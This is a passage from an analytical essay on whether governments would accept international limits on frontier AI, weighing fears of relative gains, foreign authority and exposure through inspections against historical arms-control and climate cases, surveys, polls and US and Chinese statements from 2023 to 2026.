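In August 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told senators that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American technological superiority, because the United States had much more experience of underground testing. If he was right, the Soviet Union accepted terms that favoured its rival rather than a complete ban with inspectors, which suggests that it was worried mainly about exposure. But McNamara was trying to win votes for the treaty, and Soviet leaders may not have agreed that it favoured the United States. They had tested the largest bomb in history in 1961, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it hard for the Americans to match it.

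The 1963 treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union each went on to carry out hundreds of them. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of new weapons. A limit on frontier AI could fail in the same way if it covered large training runs but not research on algorithms.

### Two American refusals in 2001

In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. In July his government rejected a draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons. The same administration made both decisions, four months apart, so a change of president or a new rival cannot explain why its objections differed.

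Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries had to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The American target was 7% below. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding targets. Governments reported their own emissions and expert teams reviewed the reports, a process that exposed few secrets. George W. Bush complained in a letter to four senators that the protocol "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the American economy.

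The first complaint sounds like a fear of relative gains, since American factories would pay for energy restrictions that their Chinese competitors escaped. But the exemption also reduced the absolute benefit, because if production moved to countries without limits, the United States would bear the cost and the climate would gain little. The second complaint was about the absolute cost of cutting emissions, which the United States would have faced even if China had accepted the same target. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that lacked commitments from developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Because the resolution set both conditions, it does not show whether meeting one would have been enough.

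The United States had accepted such exemptions before. Under the ozone treaty of 1987, it agreed to easier terms for developing countries and later to a fund to help them. Replacing ozone-damaging chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels, and American companies were well placed to sell the substitutes. The Kyoto exemption may therefore have mattered mainly because the costs were so large.

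Under the later Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, including China and India. The United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. When Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal, he repeated the complaint that China and India had easier terms. Two presidents accepted an agreement that included these competitors and Trump did not, which suggests that beliefs about the danger and the cost of reducing it mattered at least as much as whether competitors were formally exempt.

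The draft biological weapons protocol applied the same rules to all its members. They would declare laboratories and factories that could be useful for making germ weapons, and allow visits to some of them and investigations of suspected violations. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance.

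The two complaints are consistent if the transparency–security trade-off is severe, even though one implies too much inspection and the other too little. Making germ weapons takes little equipment, and a vaccine factory has much of it, so visits thorough enough to find a hidden programme would also expose the work of legitimate laboratories. American negotiators had themselves pressed for less intrusive visits, which made it easier to complain of too little inspection.

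The government did have secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines, in both cases to study defences. The concern predated the Bush administration. According to a history of the Soviet germ weapons programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, even though it had learned of an enormous Soviet programme and remained unsure that Russia had closed it. This is good evidence that fear of exposure mattered, because the United States gave up a chance to inspect the rival it suspected.

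In 1997 the United States accepted some intrusive inspections by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors into chemical plants. The fear of exposure depended on what inspectors might see in a particular industry.

### One government, two objections

The comparison suggests that the administration's objections depended on the terms of each agreement. It objected to competitors' exemptions under Kyoto, and to the risk that inspectors visiting laboratories would learn secrets. Binding China to emissions targets would not have protected American biodefence work, and weaker inspections would not have made Kyoto cheaper or ended China's exemption.

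A sceptic could reply that the Bush administration disliked binding agreements and would have found a suitable objection to each one. In December 2001 Bush also announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a decision that had little to do with foreign inspectors or exempt competitors. Many critics saw all three refusals as part of a general preference for acting alone.

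Yet the same administration signed an arms treaty with Russia in May 2002. Both countries agreed to the same limit, reducing their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty added no inspections and allowed either side to leave on three months' notice. Bush was evidently willing to accept a limit that took little rank, secrecy or freedom of action away from the United States. His government had already planned to make these cuts, so the treaty does not show what he would have given up to obtain a limit. It also does not show which of the treaty's features mattered most to him.

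### What four chosen cases can show

These cases cannot show how often each objection prevents an agreement, because they are prominent negotiations in which governments stated their complaints openly and at least some of the terms changed. The mix of causes might be different in quieter disputes, or where nobody proposed an agreement at all. As Fearon points out, unenforceable agreements also seldom reach serious negotiation, so cases like these would mostly exclude them.

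The cases can show that an obstacle is possible. Japan's departure shows that a state can reject a limit even when no inspectors are involved. The partial test ban shows that leaving out the part of an agreement that needs inspectors can help to save the rest. Estimating how much either remedy usually helps would take many more cases, and in most of them several things would again have changed at once.

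Evidence about motives is also uneven because American archives are more open than Soviet ones, so historians know more about the arguments in Washington than in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge this imbalance and treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They recommend studying the decisions made during the episode and giving less weight to its outcome. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in November 1946 is therefore useful evidence, even though no agreement followed.

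Applying these cases to AI requires further caution because AI's many civilian uses make inspection riskier, as Vaynman and Volpe's scheme implies. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas nobody yet knows where the value of better AI would level off. The United States and the Soviet Union could eventually agree on missile limits partly because a few hundred more warheads would not have let either disarm the other. If the value of better AI never levels off, a rival's lead would remain worth fearing at every level of capability.

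## Statistical studies, survey experiments and polls

Researchers can use trade data to look for relative-gains fears across many pairs of states. Trade usually makes both partners richer, and a richer partner can afford a larger army. A state that worries about this should trade more with allies, whose strength helps it, than with rivals. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this prediction in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), using trade figures from an 80-year period beginning in 1905. They found that alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and that the effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several. Allies are less likely to change sides when there are only two camps, so a state has less reason to fear that it is enriching a future enemy.

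Allies also tend to have similar interests, and sometimes similar governments, which might explain the extra trade. Morrow, Siverson and Tabares (1998), in *The Political Determinants of International Trade*, tried to separate these explanations by studying trade between the major powers from 1907 to 1990. They added measures of shared interests, democracy and alliances to a gravity model, which predicts trade from the sizes of two economies and the distance between them. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for students of political analysis, similar interests and joint democracy raised trade, but alliances did not consistently do so.

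Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, thought earlier results on alliances and trade were inconsistent because researchers had treated all alliances alike. Some allies promise only to consult each other or stay neutral, while members of a defence pact commit to fight on the same side. Long argued that defence pacts are the alliances that raise trade.

The result for shared interests does not count strongly against relative-gains theory. States that want similar things have less reason to fear each other's strength, so they might trade more for the reason Gowa and Mansfield gave. The studies disagree mainly about whether a formal alliance increases trade beyond the effect of shared interests.

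Trade may also be too mild a test of relative-gains fears. James Morrow argued in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* (1997) that these fears should seldom stop rivals from trading, because each can respond if the other spends its gains on weapons. Suppose trade makes a rival 2% richer and the rival spends 5% of its income on its armed forces. Its military spending rises by only 0.1% of its income, which the other state can match out of its own gains. A rival that gained a large lead in AI might use it much sooner and more directly than it could use gains from trade, so governments that tolerate unequal gains from trade could still refuse them in an AI agreement.

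### Monitoring, delegation and exit in existing treaties

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos studied when states accept outside supervision, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. About half of the agreements include provisions for settling disputes. Koremenos found that states tend to add these provisions when they have strong incentives to cheat or cannot easily observe each other's behaviour. In an earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that states were more likely to give an agreement a fixed term when they were unsure how its benefits would turn out.

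States therefore seem to accept some sovereignty costs when an agreement requires them, and to use time limits to protect themselves against unequal gains. But the sample includes only agreements that governments reached, so it cannot show how often either objection prevents a deal.

Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines who carries out the 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties carry out 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more than two states, the parties carry out 53% of the mechanisms, bodies set up by the treaty 26%, and existing outside bodies 21%. Bodies set up by treaties tend to have broader access than the parties do.

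Pairs of states have almost always inspected each other, although rivals who worried mainly about what the other side might learn would be expected to prefer neutral inspectors. They may dislike giving authority to a third party even more, or they may trust only their own experts to catch cheating. A single treaty can contain many of the 61 mechanisms, though, so they are not independent decisions.

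Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some have intrusive monitoring while others rely on self-reporting. She argues that the reason is uncertainty, especially when political upheaval in one state makes its rival less sure of its intentions. Inspections are most useful to a state with real doubts, because it would see little need for them if it were confident its rival would comply, and little point in an agreement if it were confident its rival would cheat.

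As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies and −10 if the rival cheats undetected. Inspections have a sovereignty cost of 3, but they detect cheating early enough that the state loses nothing from it.

| Chance that the rival is a cheat | Value without inspections | Value with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 6 | Agreement without inspections |
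| 50% | 0 | 2 | Agreement with inspections |
| 90% | −8 | −2 | No agreement |

The state dislikes inspectors equally in all three rows, but it accepts them only in the middle one. Researchers who compared how often states admit inspectors could therefore mistake a change in suspicion for a change in attitudes to sovereignty.

### Advantage or fairness

Experiments can vary a rival's gain while holding everything else constant. In *Motivations for Choice* (2002), David Rousseau used experiments to study when people care about relative gains, and found that their concern varied with the situation and with their beliefs. This supports the idea that Grieco's k, the weight given to relative gains, depends on the rival and the issue.

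But someone who turns down a deal because a foreign country would gain more may want to be ahead, or may simply think that equal shares are fair. Grieco's formula describes the first motive, since it adds value when one's own state gains more than its partner. For a person who wants fairness, any gap lowers the value, whichever state it favours. If one's own country gains 10 and k is 0.5, the two motives give these values:

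| Rival's gain | Value to someone seeking advantage | Value to someone seeking fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 |

Both people prefer the equal deal to the one that favours the rival, and they lose the same amount of value when the rival gains 14. The difference between them shows only in the top-row deal, which favours their own country.

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim described trade policies to a sample of the American population and varied whether Americans, people in the partner country or both would gain or lose. Respondents gave more weight to other Americans, especially if they thought their compatriots more deserving, and did not choose the policies with the largest total gains. Some of those who saw trade as a contest preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner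 to one that helped both, which fairness cannot explain.

Ryan Brutger and Brian Rathbun found more evidence of fairness in *Fair Share?* (2021), another experiment on American attitudes to trade. Respondents favoured equal gains and reacted badly when the partner gained more. They tended to be more forgiving of inequality that benefited the United States, so their sense of fairness was partly self-serving.

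The two studies are compatible if some people care more about fairness than others, or if being reminded of competition makes the same person care less about it. An AI limit would probably remind people of competition. People might also disagree about whether equal limits are fair, since some Americans may think a country deserves to keep a lead it earned.

### Outside authority and foreign monitors

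Climate researchers have already run an experiment that varied both how countries would share the costs of an agreement and who would monitor it. In *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed pairs of hypothetical agreements to about 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agreements also differed in their cost to households, the number of participating countries, and the penalty for missing a target. The monitor was the respondent's own government, an independent commission, the United Nations or Greenpeace.

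Respondents preferred climate agreements that cost less, divided the cost according to familiar ideas of fairness, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on violators. Who monitored compliance mattered much less than the cost, which suggests that the public cares more about the terms of a climate agreement than about who supervises it. This may not hold for AI, because inspecting a country's data centres would reveal far more secrets than measuring its emissions does.

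Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the closest experiment on AI, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

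People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, and respondents in the two leading AI powers did not share it. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them did not change the overall pattern.

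Lundgren and Tallberg compare the Chinese and American answers with research on trade and the environment, where opinions reflect a country's competitive position. Sovereignty is another possible explanation. In the survey as a whole, people who accepted some loss of national sovereignty to solve global problems were more supportive of international rules. The two explanations are hard to separate because an international rule reduces a country's freedom to decide for itself but may also restrain its rivals. Someone who feared falling behind a rival might welcome a rule that bound it, or might suspect that the rival would write the rule.

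### An experiment that would separate the objections

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how intrusive inspections would be or how much a rival would gain. An experiment that did both could show each American respondent one of four treaties with China. The treaty would either keep the American lead or set equal limits, and inspectors would either enter data centres or monitor them remotely. Every version would say that the checks catch 90% of violations within a year, so that people did not choose on-site inspections merely because they seemed more reliable. The share of respondents supporting each treaty might be:

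| | On-site inspections | Remote checks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps its lead** | 55% | 60% |
| **Equal limits** | 40% | 45% |

In these invented results, giving up the lead lowers support by 15 points and admitting inspectors lowers it by 5, so relative gains would matter three times as much as intrusion for this treaty. To tell whether people want fairness or advantage, the researchers would also need to test a version that gave China the lead. People who want fairness should prefer equal limits to either country's lead, while people who want advantage should like their own country's lead best.

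The researchers could also vary who carries out the inspections. If support fell when the inspectors were Chinese officials but recovered when they came from a neutral agency, people would be worried about exposure to China. If it fell equally for both, they would be objecting to outsiders in general. The researchers could also vary what they tell respondents about how dangerous scientists think unrestricted AI is, which would show how much alarm it takes to outweigh each objection. Chinese respondents would see the same treaties, because for them the treaty that keeps the American lead would mean accepting second place.

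The main obstacle to such a study is the number of people required. If each person judged one treaty and about half of them supported it, the study would need about 3,100 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy enough. With 200 officials, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, although showing each official several treaties would let it detect somewhat smaller ones.

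### Polls on slowing AI

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI in their country was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Concern was higher among Democrats (76%) than among Republicans (54%).

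The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) that about eight in ten poll respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

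None of these figures measures support for a treaty. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want the United States to slow down first. Support for restraint is less certain when pollsters mention the possibility of the United States slowing down first. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize staying ahead.

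A different wording gave a more favourable result. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. Yet in the company's March 2025 survey, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters may have found stricter rules easier to accept than a slowdown because rules don't necessarily slow AI development.

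An older poll, from 2024 or earlier, asked the same people before and after it raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. America's New Majority Project, a conservative campaign group, reported that 33% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible after the threat was raised, which it called "a 14% increase". If it meant percentage points, the share rose from 19%. People may answer differently just after hearing about a threat than they would a month later.

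All of these questions present China as a competitor that continues developing AI, so they measure whether Americans would accept restraint by their own country alone. That is a much harder choice than a limit on both countries. Someone worried only about falling behind could oppose a unilateral limit and support a joint one. Pollsters could test this by asking half their respondents about an American slowdown and the other half about a joint one, with the same checks on compliance.

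In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of Americans surveyed did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. Better verification might reduce this distrust.

There is less evidence that Americans would reject an international body on principle. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, asked people about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Respondents first read arguments for and against, including that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty and for an international agency to enforce it, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats.

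This result is weaker support for a frontier AI limit than it looks, because the question combined the treaty with its enforcement, and someone who wanted the ban but disliked the agency could still have said yes. A weapons ban would also not restrict commercial AI. On AI rules in general, Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. That partisan gap looks like a disagreement over sovereignty, but voters who chose independence might also have been thinking about staying ahead of other countries.

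People's views of a treaty also depend on which country they think leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Among voters who want the United States to be ahead, one who believes China leads might therefore prefer equal limits to a freeze, while one who knows that American models are ahead would prefer the freeze.

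Fewer than half of respondents to the Pew survey (43%) called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, while 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

Chinese opinion is harder to interpret, partly because people may be cautious about criticising their government's policies. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports a survey of 2,506 people conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents expected the United States to treat China as an equal trading partner, and would rather make sacrifices in a new trade war than give in. If they feel the same way about AI, a treaty that froze the American lead would be unpopular in China even if it required no inspections.

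### From the public to officials

Ordinary citizens may react to treaty proposals in much the same way as the people who negotiate them. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments that tested both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated, wealthier people in managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than others, but did not differ significantly on national and international rules. These respondents belonged to a social elite, but few are likely to have worked on arms control.

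Public opinion is probably the weakest guide to officials' views when secrets are at stake. A voter who reads that inspectors will enter a data centre has little idea what they might see there, while a defence official may know exactly which programme they would expose. Both can easily understand that limits would let China catch up. Surveys of the public are therefore likely to underestimate officials' fear of exposure compared with their fear of relative gains.

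Public opinion can also influence leaders who do not share it. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented members of the Israeli parliament with hypothetical crises and varied how much the public supported using force. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public was in favour. A president who refuses an AI limit might be responding to voters who want to stay ahead. But 64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so public opinion could also push a president towards a limit.

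*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players direct states and companies in an AI race. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, which fits Fearon's point that agreeing on terms and enforcing them are separate problems. However, the evidence is the facilitators' observations, and they did not randomly vary the terms on offer. Players also had no real secrets to protect and faced no real consequences if their country fell behind. Running the same game with four versions of a treaty, and with officials from the relevant ministries, would give a much better indication of which objection makes them refuse.

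## What governments have said and done about AI limits, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has tested four versions of a treaty on the officials who would have to sign one, but those officials have talked about AI in public since 2023, and their governments have joined some agreements and turned down others. Governments' actions are usually better evidence of their motives than their statements. A president gives up nothing by denouncing foreign control at the United Nations, whereas a government that lets foreign testers examine its companies' models accepts some exposure. Actions can mislead too, because signing a promise that requires no sacrifice does not show what a government would do if one were required.

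### From Bletchley to Shanghai, 2023 to 2025

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England in November 2023. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but accepted no limit on building them. Two weeks later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met once for these talks, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's technology.

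In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much. American policy had required human involvement since at least 2022, and it is hard to see what either country would gain by leaving that decision to software. The understanding did not provide for inspections or outside oversight.

Biden's government openly sought to stay ahead. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Trump's government kept that aim. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the United States was the leader in AI and planned to remain so. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, while China signed it. Dislike of international rule-making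 explains the American refusal better than fear of falling behind or fear of exposure, because the declaration included no caps on AI and no inspections.

In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy, *Winning the Race*. Three days later China published a plan for global AI governance, and its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The same week, Trump promised the General Assembly he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. His administration was evidently willing to discuss international verification in a field other than AI, although Trump did not say whether the system would examine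 American laboratories.

### The United States in 2026

According to ABC13, a reporter asked Trump on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, and he answered that "whoever wins AI wins." The remark sounds like a fear of relative gains, but the question was not about a limit that China would also observe. A leader who would gladly accept a joint limit might still refuse to slow down alone. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, was also discussing what the United States should do by itself when he said that he wanted "some guardrails" but that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

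In the same conversation, Trump said that the people raising alarms were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning the race would help deal with the dangers. Someone who believes this has little reason to want a limit, even one that divides the gains fairly.

In his speech to the UN nine days later, usually cited as evidence that he objects to foreign control, Trump also declared that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in AI, as Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. It would therefore be wrong to attribute each of the two September statements to a single motive. He would object to an international body with the power to hold back the leading country both because it would impose foreign control and because it could slow the United States in the race.

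Kratsios was more precise, writing after Xi's visit to Washington later that month that the United States was committed to dialogue but could not allow it to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. A government that objects mainly to foreign authority would be expected to talk freely but keep every decision for itself, and so would one that objects to limits and considers talks harmless.

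Trump's other statements that autumn are hard to reconcile. On 24 September, when he received Xi at the White House, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Around 1 October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. In Shenzhen on 19 November he said that he and Xi both favoured some minimum guardrails, which they had not defined, and that day he also said he would not allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

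His government's actions were more consistent than his statements. It held talks throughout and accepted no limit on American development. His October statement is better evidence than the one of 13 September because it concerned cooperation with China rather than a slowdown by the United States alone. Even so, he could have rejected cooperation because he doubted the danger, distrusted China or wanted to keep the lead.

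Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks, tied the lead to security more explicitly. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he argued that American companies must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers already use against computer networks. He also thought China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If that is right, a ceiling on computing power would remove much of the value of the largest American advantage. An official who sees the lead as a defence would count that as a loss of safety as well as rank, and would want to know how much harm a Chinese model below the ceiling could still do.

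### Audits at home and inspectors from abroad

In 2026 the White House reached a voluntary accord on audits with six AI companies. The accord is some evidence that Trump's government sees some danger in frontier AI, since there would be little point in auditing a harmless product. It does not show that the government would accept foreign inspectors, because a domestic audit sends no American secrets to Beijing, gives no foreigner a say in American policy and leaves the American lead intact. A government with any of the three objections (to exposure, to foreign authority or to unequal gains) could therefore accept the accord.

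In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart jointly tested models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies continued to work with both institutes after Trump returned to office. The US government has therefore tolerated foreign officials examining American frontier models, though these officials came from a close ally and could not stop a release.

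In the spring of 2026 Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that believes this has a strong reason to keep Chinese inspectors out of its data centres. American leaders have said much more in public about global control than about what inspectors might see, perhaps only because nobody has yet made them a serious offer that includes inspectors. American officials were similarly slow to think about what inspections would expose in the missile talks of the 1980s.

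The White House currently allows only allied testers who can't stop anything, which is the easiest combination to accept. It could learn more about its own objections by varying the testers' powers and nationality separately. If it let British testers delay the release of an American model, it could hardly object to all foreign authority. If it refused them that power but let Chinese testers examine models without any power to interfere, exposing models to a rival could not be its main concern.

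### What China says about the UN, sovereignty and second place

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, remains one of the clearest Chinese statements on the subject. In it, China supports discussions within the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI. It also argues that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress.

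The initiative mentions sovereignty mainly in connection with foreign products and foreign influence. It calls on AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A government worried about American chatbots spreading unwelcome political ideas could write this without having data-centre inspections in mind. The passage therefore does not amount to a refusal to admit inspectors, although the initiative does not offer to admit any.

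Chinese officials repeated these themes in 2026. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, stressed the UN's central role and said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He placed those talks within a relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. In November a journalist asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to 曾's China News Service report, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). By signing the supply-chain agreement, Washington showed that it does not object to every multilateral arrangement on AI.

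China gives up little by supporting the UN. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any enforcement there, and in the General Assembly many developing countries also want wider access to AI. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters of the organisation that Li proposed in 2025. A foreign ministry can sincerely endorse international authority while expecting lenient treatment for its own country. China has not proposed a ceiling on its own training runs, so nobody knows whether it would obey a UN body that set one.

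Chinese leaders have been blunt about being held in second place. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. More recent commentary is gentler. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), published by the state-run economic news site 中国经济网 after Xi's visit to Washington, calls on China and the United States to give up zero-sum thinking and warns that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation. A Fudan University commentary (2026) on the May summit in Beijing described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as promising.

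A country that feared a permanent American lead would likely talk about equality, which could mean equal ceilings on what each country may build or equal access to chips and markets. Chinese officials have mostly asked for access, which would help China build more. A negotiator could test which kind of equality China wants by offering a common ceiling while leaving the American restrictions on chips in place. If China refused, its complaint would be about access to technology, or about a ceiling it might struggle to reach with its own chips, and equal limits alone would not resolve it.

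When Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, he may have meant that Xi had not asked for a limit. At the time, Xi was urging that AI remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a government can insist on human control while it builds more capable systems.

China has a stricter counterpart to the American audits. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments of many AI services before companies offer them to the Chinese public. Like the American accord, this requirement reveals nothing to foreign governments. China is more open in one respect, because many of its leading developers publish models that foreign testers can download without the Chinese government's permission, but inspectors checking a cap would need to see much more than the finished model.

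### China's record on inspection

China, like the United States, has accepted foreign inspectors in some fields and refused them in others. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has received hundreds of inspections under it. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some civilian nuclear plants, although as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which ones to offer.

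During the 1996 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests, China worried about how easily other countries could order an inspection on its territory. It wanted inspections to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 votes, while the United States wanted an easier rule. They settled on 30. China signed the treaty, but neither it nor the United States has ratified it. China's willingness to bargain over four votes suggests that it feared rivals would misuse inspections, not that it rejected foreign inspectors on principle.

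Company audits are a closer parallel to AI, because American inspectors wanted to see commercial records. For more than a decade, China cited sovereignty and state secrets to stop American regulators from inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually remove those companies from American stock exchanges if China kept blocking inspections. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors examined audit papers and interviewed staff in Hong Kong. In December their agency said it had obtained complete access.

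China cited sovereignty and secrecy in refusing inspections in that case, but gave way when refusal became expensive. Holding the inspections in Hong Kong may have made them easier to accept. However, audit papers are much less sensitive than a leading AI laboratory's training methods, and the inspectors were checking accountants rather than enforcing a limit on Chinese power.

In July 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, an embarrassing subject for China. The plan included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and a deputy health minister called part of it arrogant towards science. Because the WHO is a UN agency, the refusal shows that China's support for the UN does not guarantee access for UN inspectors. A wish to protect somebody at home would explain the refusal at least as well as a wish to protect military secrets.

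China has objected to nuclear arms limits because its arsenal is much smaller than America's. In 2020 the Trump administration invited China to join arms control talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, answered that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level, but said he knew it would not. The American stockpile was then more than ten times as large. Limits at existing levels would have kept China behind, and the United States had no more reason to accept parity through a Chinese buildup than through American cuts. In July 2024 China also suspended arms control discussions for a reason unrelated to the terms, American weapons sales to Taiwan.

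### What both governments have accepted

The Beijing summit of May 2026 ended without a signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said that the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Trade officials have more experience bargaining over who gains what than inspecting military sites.

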